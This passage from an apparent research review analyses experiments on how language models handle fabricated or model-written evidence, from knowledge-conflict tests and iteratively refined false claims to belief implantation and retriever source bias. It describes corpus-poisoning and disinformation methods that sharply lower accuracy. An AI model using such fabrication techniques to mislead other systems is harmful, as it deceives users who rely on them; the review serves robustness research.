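where f_m is how often the model chose its original answer and f_c how often it chose the rival. If a model keeps its answer on 30 questions, switches on 60 and is uncertain on 10, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%. Leaving out the uncertain answers makes little difference on PopQA, where they are rare. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" for a third of the questions when it had one passage on each side, so its ratio of 50% describes only the other two thirds.

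### From stubborn to receptive

When names were swapped in the evidence, the models tended to keep their original answers, despite instructions to answer from the evidence. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 did this the most. The larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models also did it more than the smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at detecting incoherent passages.

This result agreed with *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre and colleagues, 2021), which had also used substitution. Xie and colleagues cite that paper as the main source of the view that models keep relying on memorized information despite contrary evidence.

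The passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch had the opposite effect. The table gives memorization ratios on PopQA for different mixes of evidence:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two for the rival answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for the original answer, two for the rival | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for each | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for each | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| Two for the original answer, one for the rival | 86.2% | 91.0% |

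When all the evidence supported an answer that contradicted their own, ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always switched to it. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, leading questions or common sense that is hard to override. Models' failure to switch in earlier tests therefore seems to have come largely from clumsily written evidence.

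The evidence behind this table comes from both ChatGPT and Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues added Wikipedia passages that support the correct answers, but for about 400 questions they found no suitable text, so they had ChatGPT turn the Wikidata entry into prose. Those items need to be removed before this part of the data is used as a human-written source.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that models show a strong "confirmation bias" when they see evidence for both sides. ChatGPT's score of 43.0% is poor support for this. A model with no preference would score 50%, so ChatGPT slightly favoured the passage that contradicted its own answer. GPT-4 did favour its own answer, scoring 65.4%, or 61.9% in another of the paper's tables for one passage on each side.

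A test with very short evidence is more convincing. When Xie and colleagues cut the passage supporting the rival answer down to the bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. Its choices hardly changed when they shortened the passage for its original answer in the same way. A supporting argument evidently makes ChatGPT more likely to accept an unfamiliar answer, but matters little for an answer it already gave.

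The order of the passages also matters. PaLM 2 kept its original answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72.2% when it came second. ChatGPT kept its answer slightly more often when the supporting passage came first. A test that always put the false passage last would make PaLM 2 seem far more likely to accept false evidence than one that always put it first.

### What the comparison leaves mixed together

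One kind of contradicting passage was a model's own paragraph with a name changed, and the other was new text by ChatGPT. The comparison therefore tests editing against writing from scratch. It can't show whether models are more likely to accept human or machine prose, because neither kind of passage started from human writing.

Xie and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to coherence, since a substituted passage still contains clues to the original answer, such as the Washington Monument. But the passages written from scratch also contain arguments for the rival answer, and often citations of invented authorities, as in the one about Néma. A fairer test of coherence would remove the leftover clues from a substituted passage without adding new support. If models accepted that passage about as often as one written from scratch, coherence would be the likely cause.

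The two sets of questions may also differ. Xie and colleagues describe substitution as replacing the correct answer where it appears in the model's paragraph, which suggests that they used it only where the model had been right. The new passages also cover questions the model had got wrong. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage contradicting it correctly named Otto Preminger. The memorization ratio falls by the same amount whether ChatGPT switches to a correct answer like Preminger or a false one like Néma, so the 3.7% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was fooled.

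The evidence also came from writers of unequal ability. Each model wrote the paragraph for its own answer, while ChatGPT wrote the passages for the rival answers. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answer partly because its paragraph was more persuasive than ChatGPT's passages. In a pilot with 1,000 items, models accepted rival passages from GPT-4 as readily as those from ChatGPT, which counts against a large effect. However, if models already accept nearly everything ChatGPT writes, a better writer could raise acceptance only slightly.

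In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added false documents to the Wikipedia text that fact-checking systems search when they judge FEVER claims. GROVER, a model trained to write news, produced ten articles for each claim, with the claim as the headline. The accuracy of one system, CorefBERT, fell from 73.05% to 28.59%. Adding human-written text from the web instead lowered it only to 70.44%.

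Du and colleagues take this to mean that synthetic disinformation is more effective than false content written by people. But at the step where the systems select sentences, the retrieval rate was 65% for GROVER's text and 17% for the human text.

Even that may not be the main problem, since GROVER's text lowered accuracy about 17 times as much as the human text did. Only GROVER's articles were written to fit the claims. For example, one false claim was that the wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988. The human text for it described how a match ended at Starrcade in 1998, which does not support the claim. A proper comparison would need people to write articles from the same headlines as GROVER.

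### GPT-5 and refined fabrications

Xie and colleagues tested models from 2023, and newer ones might resist false evidence better. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models or settings, including GPT-5. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty. The hard claims stay close to the article but distort its conclusion.

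GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim. These first drafts are the simple fabrications. GPT-4.1 then criticised and revised them over several rounds to make them more believable.

The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues count any rating up to 3 as a correct rejection. The table shows the share of the 1,600 hard claims that four of the models or settings rejected:

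| Evidence shown with the claim | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-turbo with reasoning | Qwen-turbo without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 90.1% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| Simple fabrication | 99.0% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| After one round of revision | 38.8% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 69.5% |
| After three rounds | 25.6% | 35.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| After five rounds | 24.6% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 52.0% |

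Simple fabrications made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, perhaps because weak support for a claim is a reason to doubt it. Revising the fabrications once cut its accuracy by 60 points, and further rounds of revision lowered it by much less.

The jump after the first round reflects a change in the type of text as well as better writing. For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America, the first draft of the evidence was a casual comment from someone surprised to learn that eclipses could do this, while the revised versions read like news reports. Most people would give a news report more weight than a stranger's remark, whoever wrote them. The average length of the evidence also rose from 23 words to 51 after three rounds.

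It's also unclear how much the evidence contradicted what the models had already learned. Xie and colleagues first established what each model believed, but Wan and colleagues only asked models to rate the claims without evidence. GPT-5 might reject a claim about a local news story because it has learned facts that contradict the claim, or because it doubts any surprising claim without support. In the second case, raising its rating after three apparently independent reports is fairly reasonable.

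The prompt adds to this effect by asking whether the model believes the claim "based on the provided evidence". That wording invites an answer about grounding, but the answer is scored as one about truth.

The lack of true claims is a more serious gap, because a model that rejected everything would get 100% on this test. Wan and colleagues propose a remedy in which a second model reads the evidence first and adds a warning. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's accuracy on the hard claims rose from 25.6% to 64.4%. But the second model is told to add a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, which good evidence for a true claim would also do. Without true claims in the test, we can't tell whether the warnings help models spot false evidence or may simply make them doubt everything.

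The effect also appears with claims that GPT-4.1 did not invent. Wan and colleagues took 250 false claims from 16 existing collections of misinformation and produced evidence for them in the same way. GPT-5 rejected 96.0% of the claims when given no evidence, 94.0% when given simple fabrications and 57.2% when given fabrications revised over three rounds. The fall is smaller but follows the same pattern, so a newer model and better general knowledge did not prevent the problem.

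### Documents that are plainly wrong

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested systems that can run many searches before they answer. They replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which wrote one new document for each search. This let them separately control a document's relevance, its factual accuracy and how trustworthy its source looked. They ran 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions take persistent searching to answer.

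Three people checked a sample of 50 documents to see whether Gemma had followed its instructions, with at least two judging each document. Their judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factual accuracy. They called documents meant to be false "not factual" in 30 of 31 judgments, but they also did so in 13 of 69 judgments of documents meant to be accurate. The false documents are therefore reliably false, but some of those meant to be accurate probably contain mistakes.

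When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, hardly any system answered any question correctly. Rousseau and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since models with no search tool could also answer many HotpotQA questions but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus. The near-zero scores on BrowseComp-Plus also suggest that the false documents rarely revealed the right answer.

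GPT-5-mini thus looks much more resistant than the models in the other two studies. The way the false evidence was written could explain the difference. Gemma had to introduce "severe factual errors", and one result describes Claude Debussy, born in 1862, as a Baroque composer of the 17th century. The false documents also don't have to agree with one another, so a system that searches several times may get contradictory stories. In Xie and colleagues' study, by contrast, all the passages against a model's answer supported the same rival answer, and in Wan and colleagues' study, each set of evidence supported a single claim.

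Rousseau and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the source looked while keeping the facts correct. The untrustworthy documents imitated a clickbait website and appeared under the address of a known misinformation site. Search-R1, a small open system trained to search, answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly whatever the source looked like. When the source looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting declined to answer in 22.5% of cases, up from 14.0%. At its high setting, it tended to keep searching, and the share of runs that used all 100 searches rose from 32.0% to 62.7%.

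Search-R1 got the better score by ignoring the warning signs in the documents, but only because the documents were correct. If they had been false, ignoring the signs would have been a weakness.

### Do models notice that the evidence is fabricated?

A reader could notice that a document is false, that its source is unreliable or that a language model wrote it. These are separate properties, since both people and models can write accurate or false documents. None of the experiments above asked the tested model whether it thought a document was machine-written, so they give only indirect evidence about whether models notice this.

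Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the authenticity of their revised fabricated evidence from 1 to 5. It gave an average of 4.10, compared with 3.27 for fabrications from an earlier method. GPT-5 did not rate any genuine reports, so we don't know whether it would have scored them higher.

People also do poorly at detecting machine-written evidence. Du and colleagues showed paid online workers sets of five evidence passages and asked which a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6% of the machine-written passages, and 48.6% of the passages they picked were machine-written. These workers had no special training, and GROVER is far weaker than current models. Du and colleagues also note that earlier research had trained language models to detect GROVER's text with some success. But a model that can be trained to detect generated text won't necessarily do so while answering a question.

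Models that show their reasoning seldom mention doubts about the facts or the source. Rousseau and colleagues sampled 15,400 reasoning steps and had another model look for such doubts. Search-R1 and another small system, AutoRefine, almost never voiced any. Two others often said that a document was irrelevant but rarely questioned its accuracy or source. Voicing doubts did not clearly lead to better answers. OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, so we can't compare them directly with the open systems.

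A model may go along with a false statement without accepting it as true. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labelled field of the instructions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model used one of these facts, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "incorrect" came up more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. For the unmodified model, they measured this while it processed answers written by another version of the model, although measuring it on the prompt alone gave similar results. The false facts were single statements, so a well-written document might produce a different result.

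Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used longer texts in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false facts, they had Claude write 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible, and they kept the most effective one. Given these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B used the false facts when it wrote code or made estimates. When a second model argued against a false fact, or when Llama was told to apply extra scrutiny, it often stopped accepting the fact.

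Training had a more lasting effect. Slocum and colleagues trained copies of the same model on about 40,000 generated documents for a single false fact, and those copies mostly kept affirming it under the same pressure, except when it contradicted basic science or history. A few passages in a prompt may therefore change a model's answers during a task without changing its answers when challenged. Xie and colleagues' multiple-choice format can't separate these two effects, because a model has to pick the same option whether it is only reporting that the passage gives Néma as the answer or now accepts that answer as true.

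### What a receptiveness score measures

A test of receptiveness measures how often a model accepts false evidence. The score depends on the writer of the evidence as well as the model reading it. GPT-5 rejected either 99.0% or 24.6% of the hard claims, depending on how much work had gone into the evidence.

Better writing lowers some models' scores more than others, which changes their ranking. With simple fabrications, GPT-5 came first of the seven models and settings and Llama 3 8B came sixth. After three rounds of revision, Llama 3 8B was second and GPT-5 fifth. With about 1,600 claims, chance is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. Someone choosing a model for its resistance to false documents would pick GPT-5 based on one version of the test and a much smaller, older model based on the other.

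Qwen-turbo shows a similar pattern. Its reasoning mode barely changed accuracy on simple fabrications but lowered it by 26 points after three rounds. Wan and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning give too much weight to whether evidence is coherent. If so, tests that use crude, incoherent evidence will miss this weakness.

Scores from different years are hard to compare if a designer uses the newest model to write the evidence each year, because a falling score could mean that the tested models accept false evidence more readily or that the writing model has improved. Reusing the old passages holds the writer constant, and running the old tested models on the new passages shows how much harder the test has become. Reporting scores for several grades of evidence, from a bare statement to a carefully revised document, also helps.

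Tests should also include true claims, supported by evidence as polished as the evidence for the false ones. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and 95% of true ones, while another accepts 45% of false claims and 50% of true ones, the second will look more resistant on a test with only false claims, but it is worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

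## Human and model passages side by side

When a model accepts a polished fabrication, it may be responding to the polish, or it may follow model-written text more readily than human text in general. Researchers can test the second explanation by putting a human-written passage and a model-written passage with different answers in the same prompt and seeing which answer the reader model gives. Two experiments from 2024 did this with some of the same reader models and questions, and reached opposite conclusions. Neither used a retriever to choose between human and generated text, so retrievers' preferences did not affect the results.

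### A Wikipedia extract against a made-to-order passage

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google. For each question, a retriever found the best-matching Wikipedia passage of about 100 words. The model being tested then generated a second passage from a prompt that asked for background to answer the question at about the same length. The two kinds of passage differed in average length by about 3%.

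Two filters removed most of the questions:

- The reader answered from each passage separately. A question stayed in only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which makes it likely that the reader took it from there.
- Exactly one of the two answers had to be correct.

This left two groups, each with roughly a tenth of the original questions. Only the retrieved passage led to the right answer in one group, and only the generated passage did in the other.

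Tan and colleagues then gave each reader both passages in random order and counted exact matches with the reference answers. The readers got 71% to 95% of the questions right when only the generated passage was right. They got 15% to 22% right when only the retrieved passage was right, even though they had answered all of these questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

To measure which passage the reader followed, the researchers defined

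$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where ρ_gen is the share of final answers that match the answer from the generated passage, and ρ_ret is the share that match the answer from the retrieved one. A score of 1 means the reader always follows the generated passage, and −1 means it always follows the retrieved one. In one set of questions where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.83% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 12.91% of the time. Its DiffGR is (67.83 − 12.91) / (67.83 + 12.91) = 0.68, and a perfect reader would have scored −1.

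DiffGR excludes answers that match neither passage, which were about 19% of the answers in this example. Even if GPT-3.5 had taken all of those from the retrieved passage, the score would still be 0.36.

### Belief, similarity and completeness

Each model had written the generated passage it read, so it may have preferred that passage because it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. To check this, Tan and colleagues asked each model the questions with no passage and kept only those for which this closed-book answer differed from the answers in both passages. If such a match explained the preference, DiffGR should have dropped towards zero. Instead, it went from 0.66 to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions and from 0.60 to 0.58 for Llama 2 13B.

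This is good evidence that agreement with the reader's first answer is not the main cause. But a model that gives one answer from memory and writes another into a passage likely assigns substantial probability to both. A single closed-book answer can't rule out that the passage contained the reader's second guess.

The generated passages also resembled the questions more closely. One question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The first sentence of the generated passage repeats most of the question and gives the wrong answer, "Westwall". The Wikipedia extract first explains that the name refers to two lines, and only mentions the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, in its third sentence.

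On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. Tan and colleagues divided the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap, and DiffGR tended to be higher in the groups with larger gaps. This correlation doesn't show that overlap causes the difference, because a passage that shares few words with the question may also be harder to understand. The researchers also tried to generate passages with low overlap, but had trouble getting models to write ones that still answered the question.

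Completeness had a clearer effect. The Wikipedia passages are fixed-length extracts, and the one about the Siegfried Line stops mid-sentence. Tan and colleagues therefore had the models write longer passages and cut them to about 100 words at the end of a sentence. They compared these with passages written to that length, using only questions to which both passages were about equally similar. On Natural Questions, cutting the passages lowered DiffGR from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B. On TriviaQA, DiffGR fell from 0.62 to 0.28 for Llama 2 13B but only from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5. Cutting passages mid-sentence made little further difference.

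The researchers conclude that readers favour passages with a complete line of thought. Repetition could also explain some of the drop after cutting. The uncut Siegfried passage repeats near the end that the Allies called the line the Westwall, while the cut version stops before that point. Even after cutting, readers followed the generated passage more often than the retrieved one, so completeness explains only part of their preference.

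### Paraphrases with swapped answers

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) controlled the content of the passages much more closely in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They took 1,000 questions with human-written passages from Natural Questions and another 1,000 from MS MARCO, a similar collection from Microsoft. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each rewrote every passage in their own style, with instructions to keep the same information.

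The two models also made up false answers in the same form as the true ones, and the researchers substituted these into copies of all three versions. For example, a human passage dating a Meat Loaf album to September 1977 would get a copy with a different date, and so would each paraphrase. This gave six passages per question, a true and a false copy of each version.

The paraphrases kept the content but had a recognisably different style. On Natural Questions, human passages had an average perplexity of 36.1, compared with 24.7 for GPT-3.5's versions and 19.4 for Llama's. Length was less well controlled, with Llama's paraphrases of MS MARCO passages averaging 97 words, compared with 69 for the originals.

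To find out what the models already knew, Chen and colleagues asked each question five times without a passage. Five correct answers counted as full knowledge, one to four as partial knowledge and none as no knowledge. GPT-3.5 had full knowledge of 44% of the Natural Questions items and no knowledge of 37%. Llama had full knowledge of 33% and no knowledge of 52%.

Asking a closed-book question five times catches much of the weak knowledge that asking it once would often miss, but not all of it. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly on each try would still fail all five tries about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

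### Rating a passage and reading it

Chen and colleagues first had the models rate single passages from 1 to 5. A quality prompt asked how good the passage was, considering its style and factuality, without showing the question. A relevance prompt showed the question and asked how suitable the passage was for answering it. The table shows how much higher each model rated its own true paraphrase than the true human passage:

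| Rater and questions | Quality prompt | Relevance prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | +0.13 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | +0.13 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | +0.24 | +0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | +0.37 | +0.23 |

Asking about relevance largely removed GPT-3.5's preference but more than doubled Llama's on Natural Questions. On that dataset, Llama gave its own false passages an average relevance score of 3.31 and the true human passages 2.90. GPT-3.5 rated the true human passages higher, 3.27 to 3.00.

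The researchers describe the quality ratings as self-preference, but GPT-3.5 rated Llama's paraphrases even higher than its own. A shared preference for model-written text fits that result better.

In the reading test, the model saw a question and two passages, gave an answer and named the passage it had used. When one passage was true and the other false, the answer showed which one the model had followed. The next table compares these results with those of Tan and colleagues. The percentages for Chen and colleagues show how often the model followed the true passage.

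| Experiment and reader | Only the human passage was right | Only the reader's own passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 15% | 92% |
| Tan and colleagues, Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B | 19% | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 70% | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B | 81% | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues, MS MARCO, GPT-3.5 | 69% | 69% |
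| Chen and colleagues, MS MARCO, Llama 2 70B | 67% | 68% |

When the content was matched, whether a person or the model had written the true passage made almost no difference to the model's answers. This was also true for Llama on Natural Questions, although its relevance ratings there had favoured its own false text. A model's rating of a passage is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer will follow that passage.

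The results are less clear when both passages are true or both are false. Across all such pairs, GPT-3.5 named its own passage over the human one 57% of the time on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO, while Llama did so 52% and 41% of the time. GPT-3.5 seems to have slightly preferred its own text, since chance would rarely produce more than 53% with 1,000 questions, although Chen and colleagues call the models approximately neutral. Position mattered more, since GPT-3.5 named the first passage over 70% of the time.

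Self-preference was strongest when both passages were false. On Natural Questions, the two models chose their own passage 63% to 68% of the time, whether the competing passage came from a person or the other model. On MS MARCO, they did so 50% to 58% of the time. If the two passages gave different false answers, a model may have found its own more plausible, but that wouldn't explain why the effect was much weaker on MS MARCO.

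### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments use GPT-3.5 and Natural Questions, so their results must differ mainly because of the passages and the selection of questions. Tan and colleagues let the model write whatever would answer the question, while Chen and colleagues made it keep to the content of a human passage.

In a small test, Chen and colleagues had the models write passages from a question and its correct answer, then compared these with ordinary passages that also contained the correct answer. GPT-3.5, which had been nearly neutral about paraphrases, chose the passage written to fit the question 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO.

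Llama 2 70B did not follow this pattern. It named the made-to-order passage 38% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO. With only 100 passages per set, the MS MARCO result could easily be chance, but the Natural Questions result suggests a preference for the ordinary passage. Fit to the question therefore explains the clash well for GPT-3.5 but poorly for Llama 2 70B, even though smaller Llama 2 models followed made-to-order passages in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

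The choice of questions could also have contributed to the score of 15%. Tan and colleagues' group with a correct Wikipedia passage contains only questions for which the generated passage was wrong, so the reader model often lacked the right answer in memory. But hard questions alone can't account for a score that low, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment GPT-3.5 followed the true passage on 59% of the questions it had failed five times out of five.

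The two experiments also used different kinds of false passages. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, they were mistakes that a model had made while writing freely, so the rest of the text fit the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues swapped the answer and left the surrounding text alone. Xie and colleagues found that models often resist such passages because of leftover clues. Those clues may be why readers with no prior knowledge still chose the true passage 57% to 75% of the time, though Chen and colleagues credit the models with an ability to recognise factual content. Either way, the clues were in both human and model passages, so they don't explain why authorship made so little difference.

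Tan and colleagues' design would separate authorship from fit if it also included passages written by people for each question and model paraphrases of the Wikipedia extracts. If reader models followed the made-to-order human passages as often as the generated ones, test designers would need to worry about how well a passage fits its question and much less about who wrote it.

### Whose text do readers prefer?

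Tan and colleagues also had each of their four reader models choose between Wikipedia passages and passages generated by each of the four. On the Natural Questions items where only the Wikipedia passage was right, every reader favoured the generated passage, whichever model had written it. Most readers favoured their own passages the most, but Llama 2 7B preferred those of Llama 2 13B.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed these scores. DiffGR averaged 0.60 when the reader had written the passage, 0.56 when another model from its family had, and 0.39 when a model from the other family had. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore extends to the whole family.

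A passage generated by the reader tends to repeat the reader's own closed-book answer, which complicates even this comparison. Tan and colleagues also report separate results for questions where the closed-book answer matched neither passage. Averaging these in the same way gives 0.57, 0.54 and 0.43. The advantage of a reader's own passages over those from the other family shrinks from about 0.20 to 0.14, which suggests that agreement with the closed-book answer accounts for some of it.

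Tasks with no right answer avoid this problem. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products, research papers and, in a later version, films, based on one description by a person and one by a model. Both descriptions covered the same item. Each of the five models in the later version chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

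Żatuchin found that these models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's habits (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a 5-point advantage, but it could have missed a 3-point one. The models clearly preferred model-written advertising and summaries but showed little sign of favouring their own.

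### Telling the reader who wrote each document

None of these experiments showed the reader who had written a passage. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) tested the effect of adding that information. The work first appeared as *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024). Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 answered 500 questions from each of Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Each prompt had up to ten documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the reader had to cite the documents it used.

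Llama 3 paraphrased all the documents without adding information. Two annotators confirmed that every paraphrase of an answer document still contained the answer. They also checked the other documents for a tenth of the questions. The prompt then labeled each document as human-written or model-generated, sometimes falsely.

To separate the label from the style, Abolghasemi used documents that all had the same kind of author and changed only the labels. The table gives precision on Natural Questions, which is the percentage of citations that pointed to the answer document:

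| Reader and actual author of all documents | Answer document labelled human, others labelled model | Answer document labelled model, others labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, people | 52.3 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 | 48.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, people | 57.4 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 | 59.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4, people | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 | 66.1 | 61.7 |

All three readers cited the answer document more precisely when it was labeled as human-written and the others as model-written, regardless of who wrote the documents. The labels affected the answers much less. With human-written documents, GPT-4 answered 78.4% correctly in the first condition and 79.4% in the second. A test that scores citations would therefore detect an effect of authorship labels that a test scoring only answers might miss.

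In the runs without labels, which show the effect of style, precision was 0.8 to 4.3 points higher when the answer document was human-written and the others were paraphrases than in the reverse arrangement. Even Llama 3, which had written the paraphrases, did not favor them. Chen and colleagues likewise found little preference for model style when the content is the same.

Abolghasemi suggests that the preference for human labels could be a competing explanation for findings that models favour generated text. This seems unlikely, since Tan and colleagues' readers saw no labels. The two findings are compatible, because a reader can favour text written to fit the question and also give more credit to a document marked as human.

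Newer models also respond to source labels, but the word "human" may matter less than the expertise it implies. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, a question along with answers attributed to experts, friends or other LLMs. When nine "experts" all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed it 36.5% of the time. They followed nine "other LLMs" 16.0% of the time and nine "friends" about as often. When a friend and an LLM disagreed and the model changed its answer, it usually switched to the LLM's answer.

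These labels were attached to bare answers, so the results might differ for documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used conflicting documents and found that 13 models ranked the credibility of sources consistently. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. A benchmark that names the publishers of human articles but leaves generated passages unattributed would mix these effects with any effect of the writing.

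### Newer readers

A brief literature search found no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of Tan and colleagues' or Chen and colleagues' experiments on readers. The closest study, *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on 2,391 items from Natural Questions. Each reader got five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. The study compared the original pages with 13 altered versions, including paraphrases by two larger models.

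Qwen got 81.3% right with the original pages, and 80.5% and 81.2% with the two paraphrases. Gemma's and Llama's scores changed just as little. Only Mistral Nemo improved significantly, from 73.9% to 77.0%, and with only one of the paraphrases. Gemma and Llama did not consistently do better with text from their own families. Across all the versions, the most important factor was whether the text still contained the answer after rewriting.

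Tailoring the text to the question made little difference either. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model received each page along with the question and wrote a summary that averaged less than 2% of the page's length. Qwen scored 80.8% with these summaries, almost the same as with the full pages. GPT-3.5's strong preference for passages written to fit the question may therefore matter mainly when a model has two passages to choose between.

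Ross and colleagues altered all five pages in a prompt in the same way, so they did not test that kind of competition. Their results show that these readers can use a model's paraphrase about as well as the original. Accuracy on uniformly rewritten pages can't show which passage a newer reader follows when a human extract and a generated passage disagree.

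## Which documents retrievers put in front of the model

In the experiments on readers, the researchers chose the passages in the prompt. In a working system, a retriever chooses them by scoring every document in a collection against the question and passing on the best few. If the collection has both a human-written and a generated version of a passage, the retriever determines which one the reader receives.

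The retriever's ranking of documents can change a truthfulness score even when the model reading them stays the same. Suppose each of 100 questions has a human-written passage, which is always correct, and a generated passage, which is wrong for 10 of the questions. The model sees only the top passage and repeats its answer. If ranking doesn't depend on accuracy, the model will give about 5 wrong answers when the retriever puts the generated passage first half the time, and about 7 when it does so 70% of the time.

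Older retrievers, such as BM25, count the words a document shares with the question and give rare words more weight. Neural retrievers compare the embeddings of the question and each document. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each top document and then reorders those documents.

### The first reports of source bias

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite all the scientific abstracts in SciFact and 109,739 passages from NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions. The prompt did not include the question, so Llama 2 couldn't tailor the rewrites to it. The researchers then mixed the rewrites with the originals and gave each rewrite the same relevance label as its original.

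Copying the labels is fair only if the rewrites kept the relevant content. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing who had written which version. The majority judged the two versions equally relevant in every SciFact pair and in 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

To score the rankings, Dai and colleagues used NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when more of the top k documents are relevant and when they come earlier. For k = 1 and yes-or-no labels, it is simply the percentage of questions for which the top document is relevant. They computed it once for human documents and once for generated ones, each time counting the other kind as irrelevant, and compared the two:

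$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{generated}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{generated}}\right)}\times 100\%$$

A negative Relative Δ means that generated text ranked higher. For example, the neural retriever ANCE ranked a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of SciFact claims and a relevant generated rewrite first for 24.7%, so this value is (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0 = −47%.

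All four neural retrievers ranked the rewrites higher on both collections, with values from −7% to −52%. Dai and colleagues named this preference "source bias". BM25 ranked the human-written originals higher, at +24% on SciFact and +17% on NQ320K, perhaps because people had also written the questions and used similar words. Re-ranking BM25's SciFact results with monoT5, a neural model, changed the +24% to −67%.

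The preference was much weaker when more of the top results were counted. ANCE's −47% for the top SciFact document shrank to −14% for the top five. A model that receives five documents will often get both versions, so source bias matters most in systems that pass on only one or two.

### Cocktail

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets. Fifteen are standard retrieval datasets from before ChatGPT, including FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER. Llama 2 rewrote every human passage, again without seeing the questions. The sixteenth, NQ-UTD, has 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024. Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini could answer them from memory.

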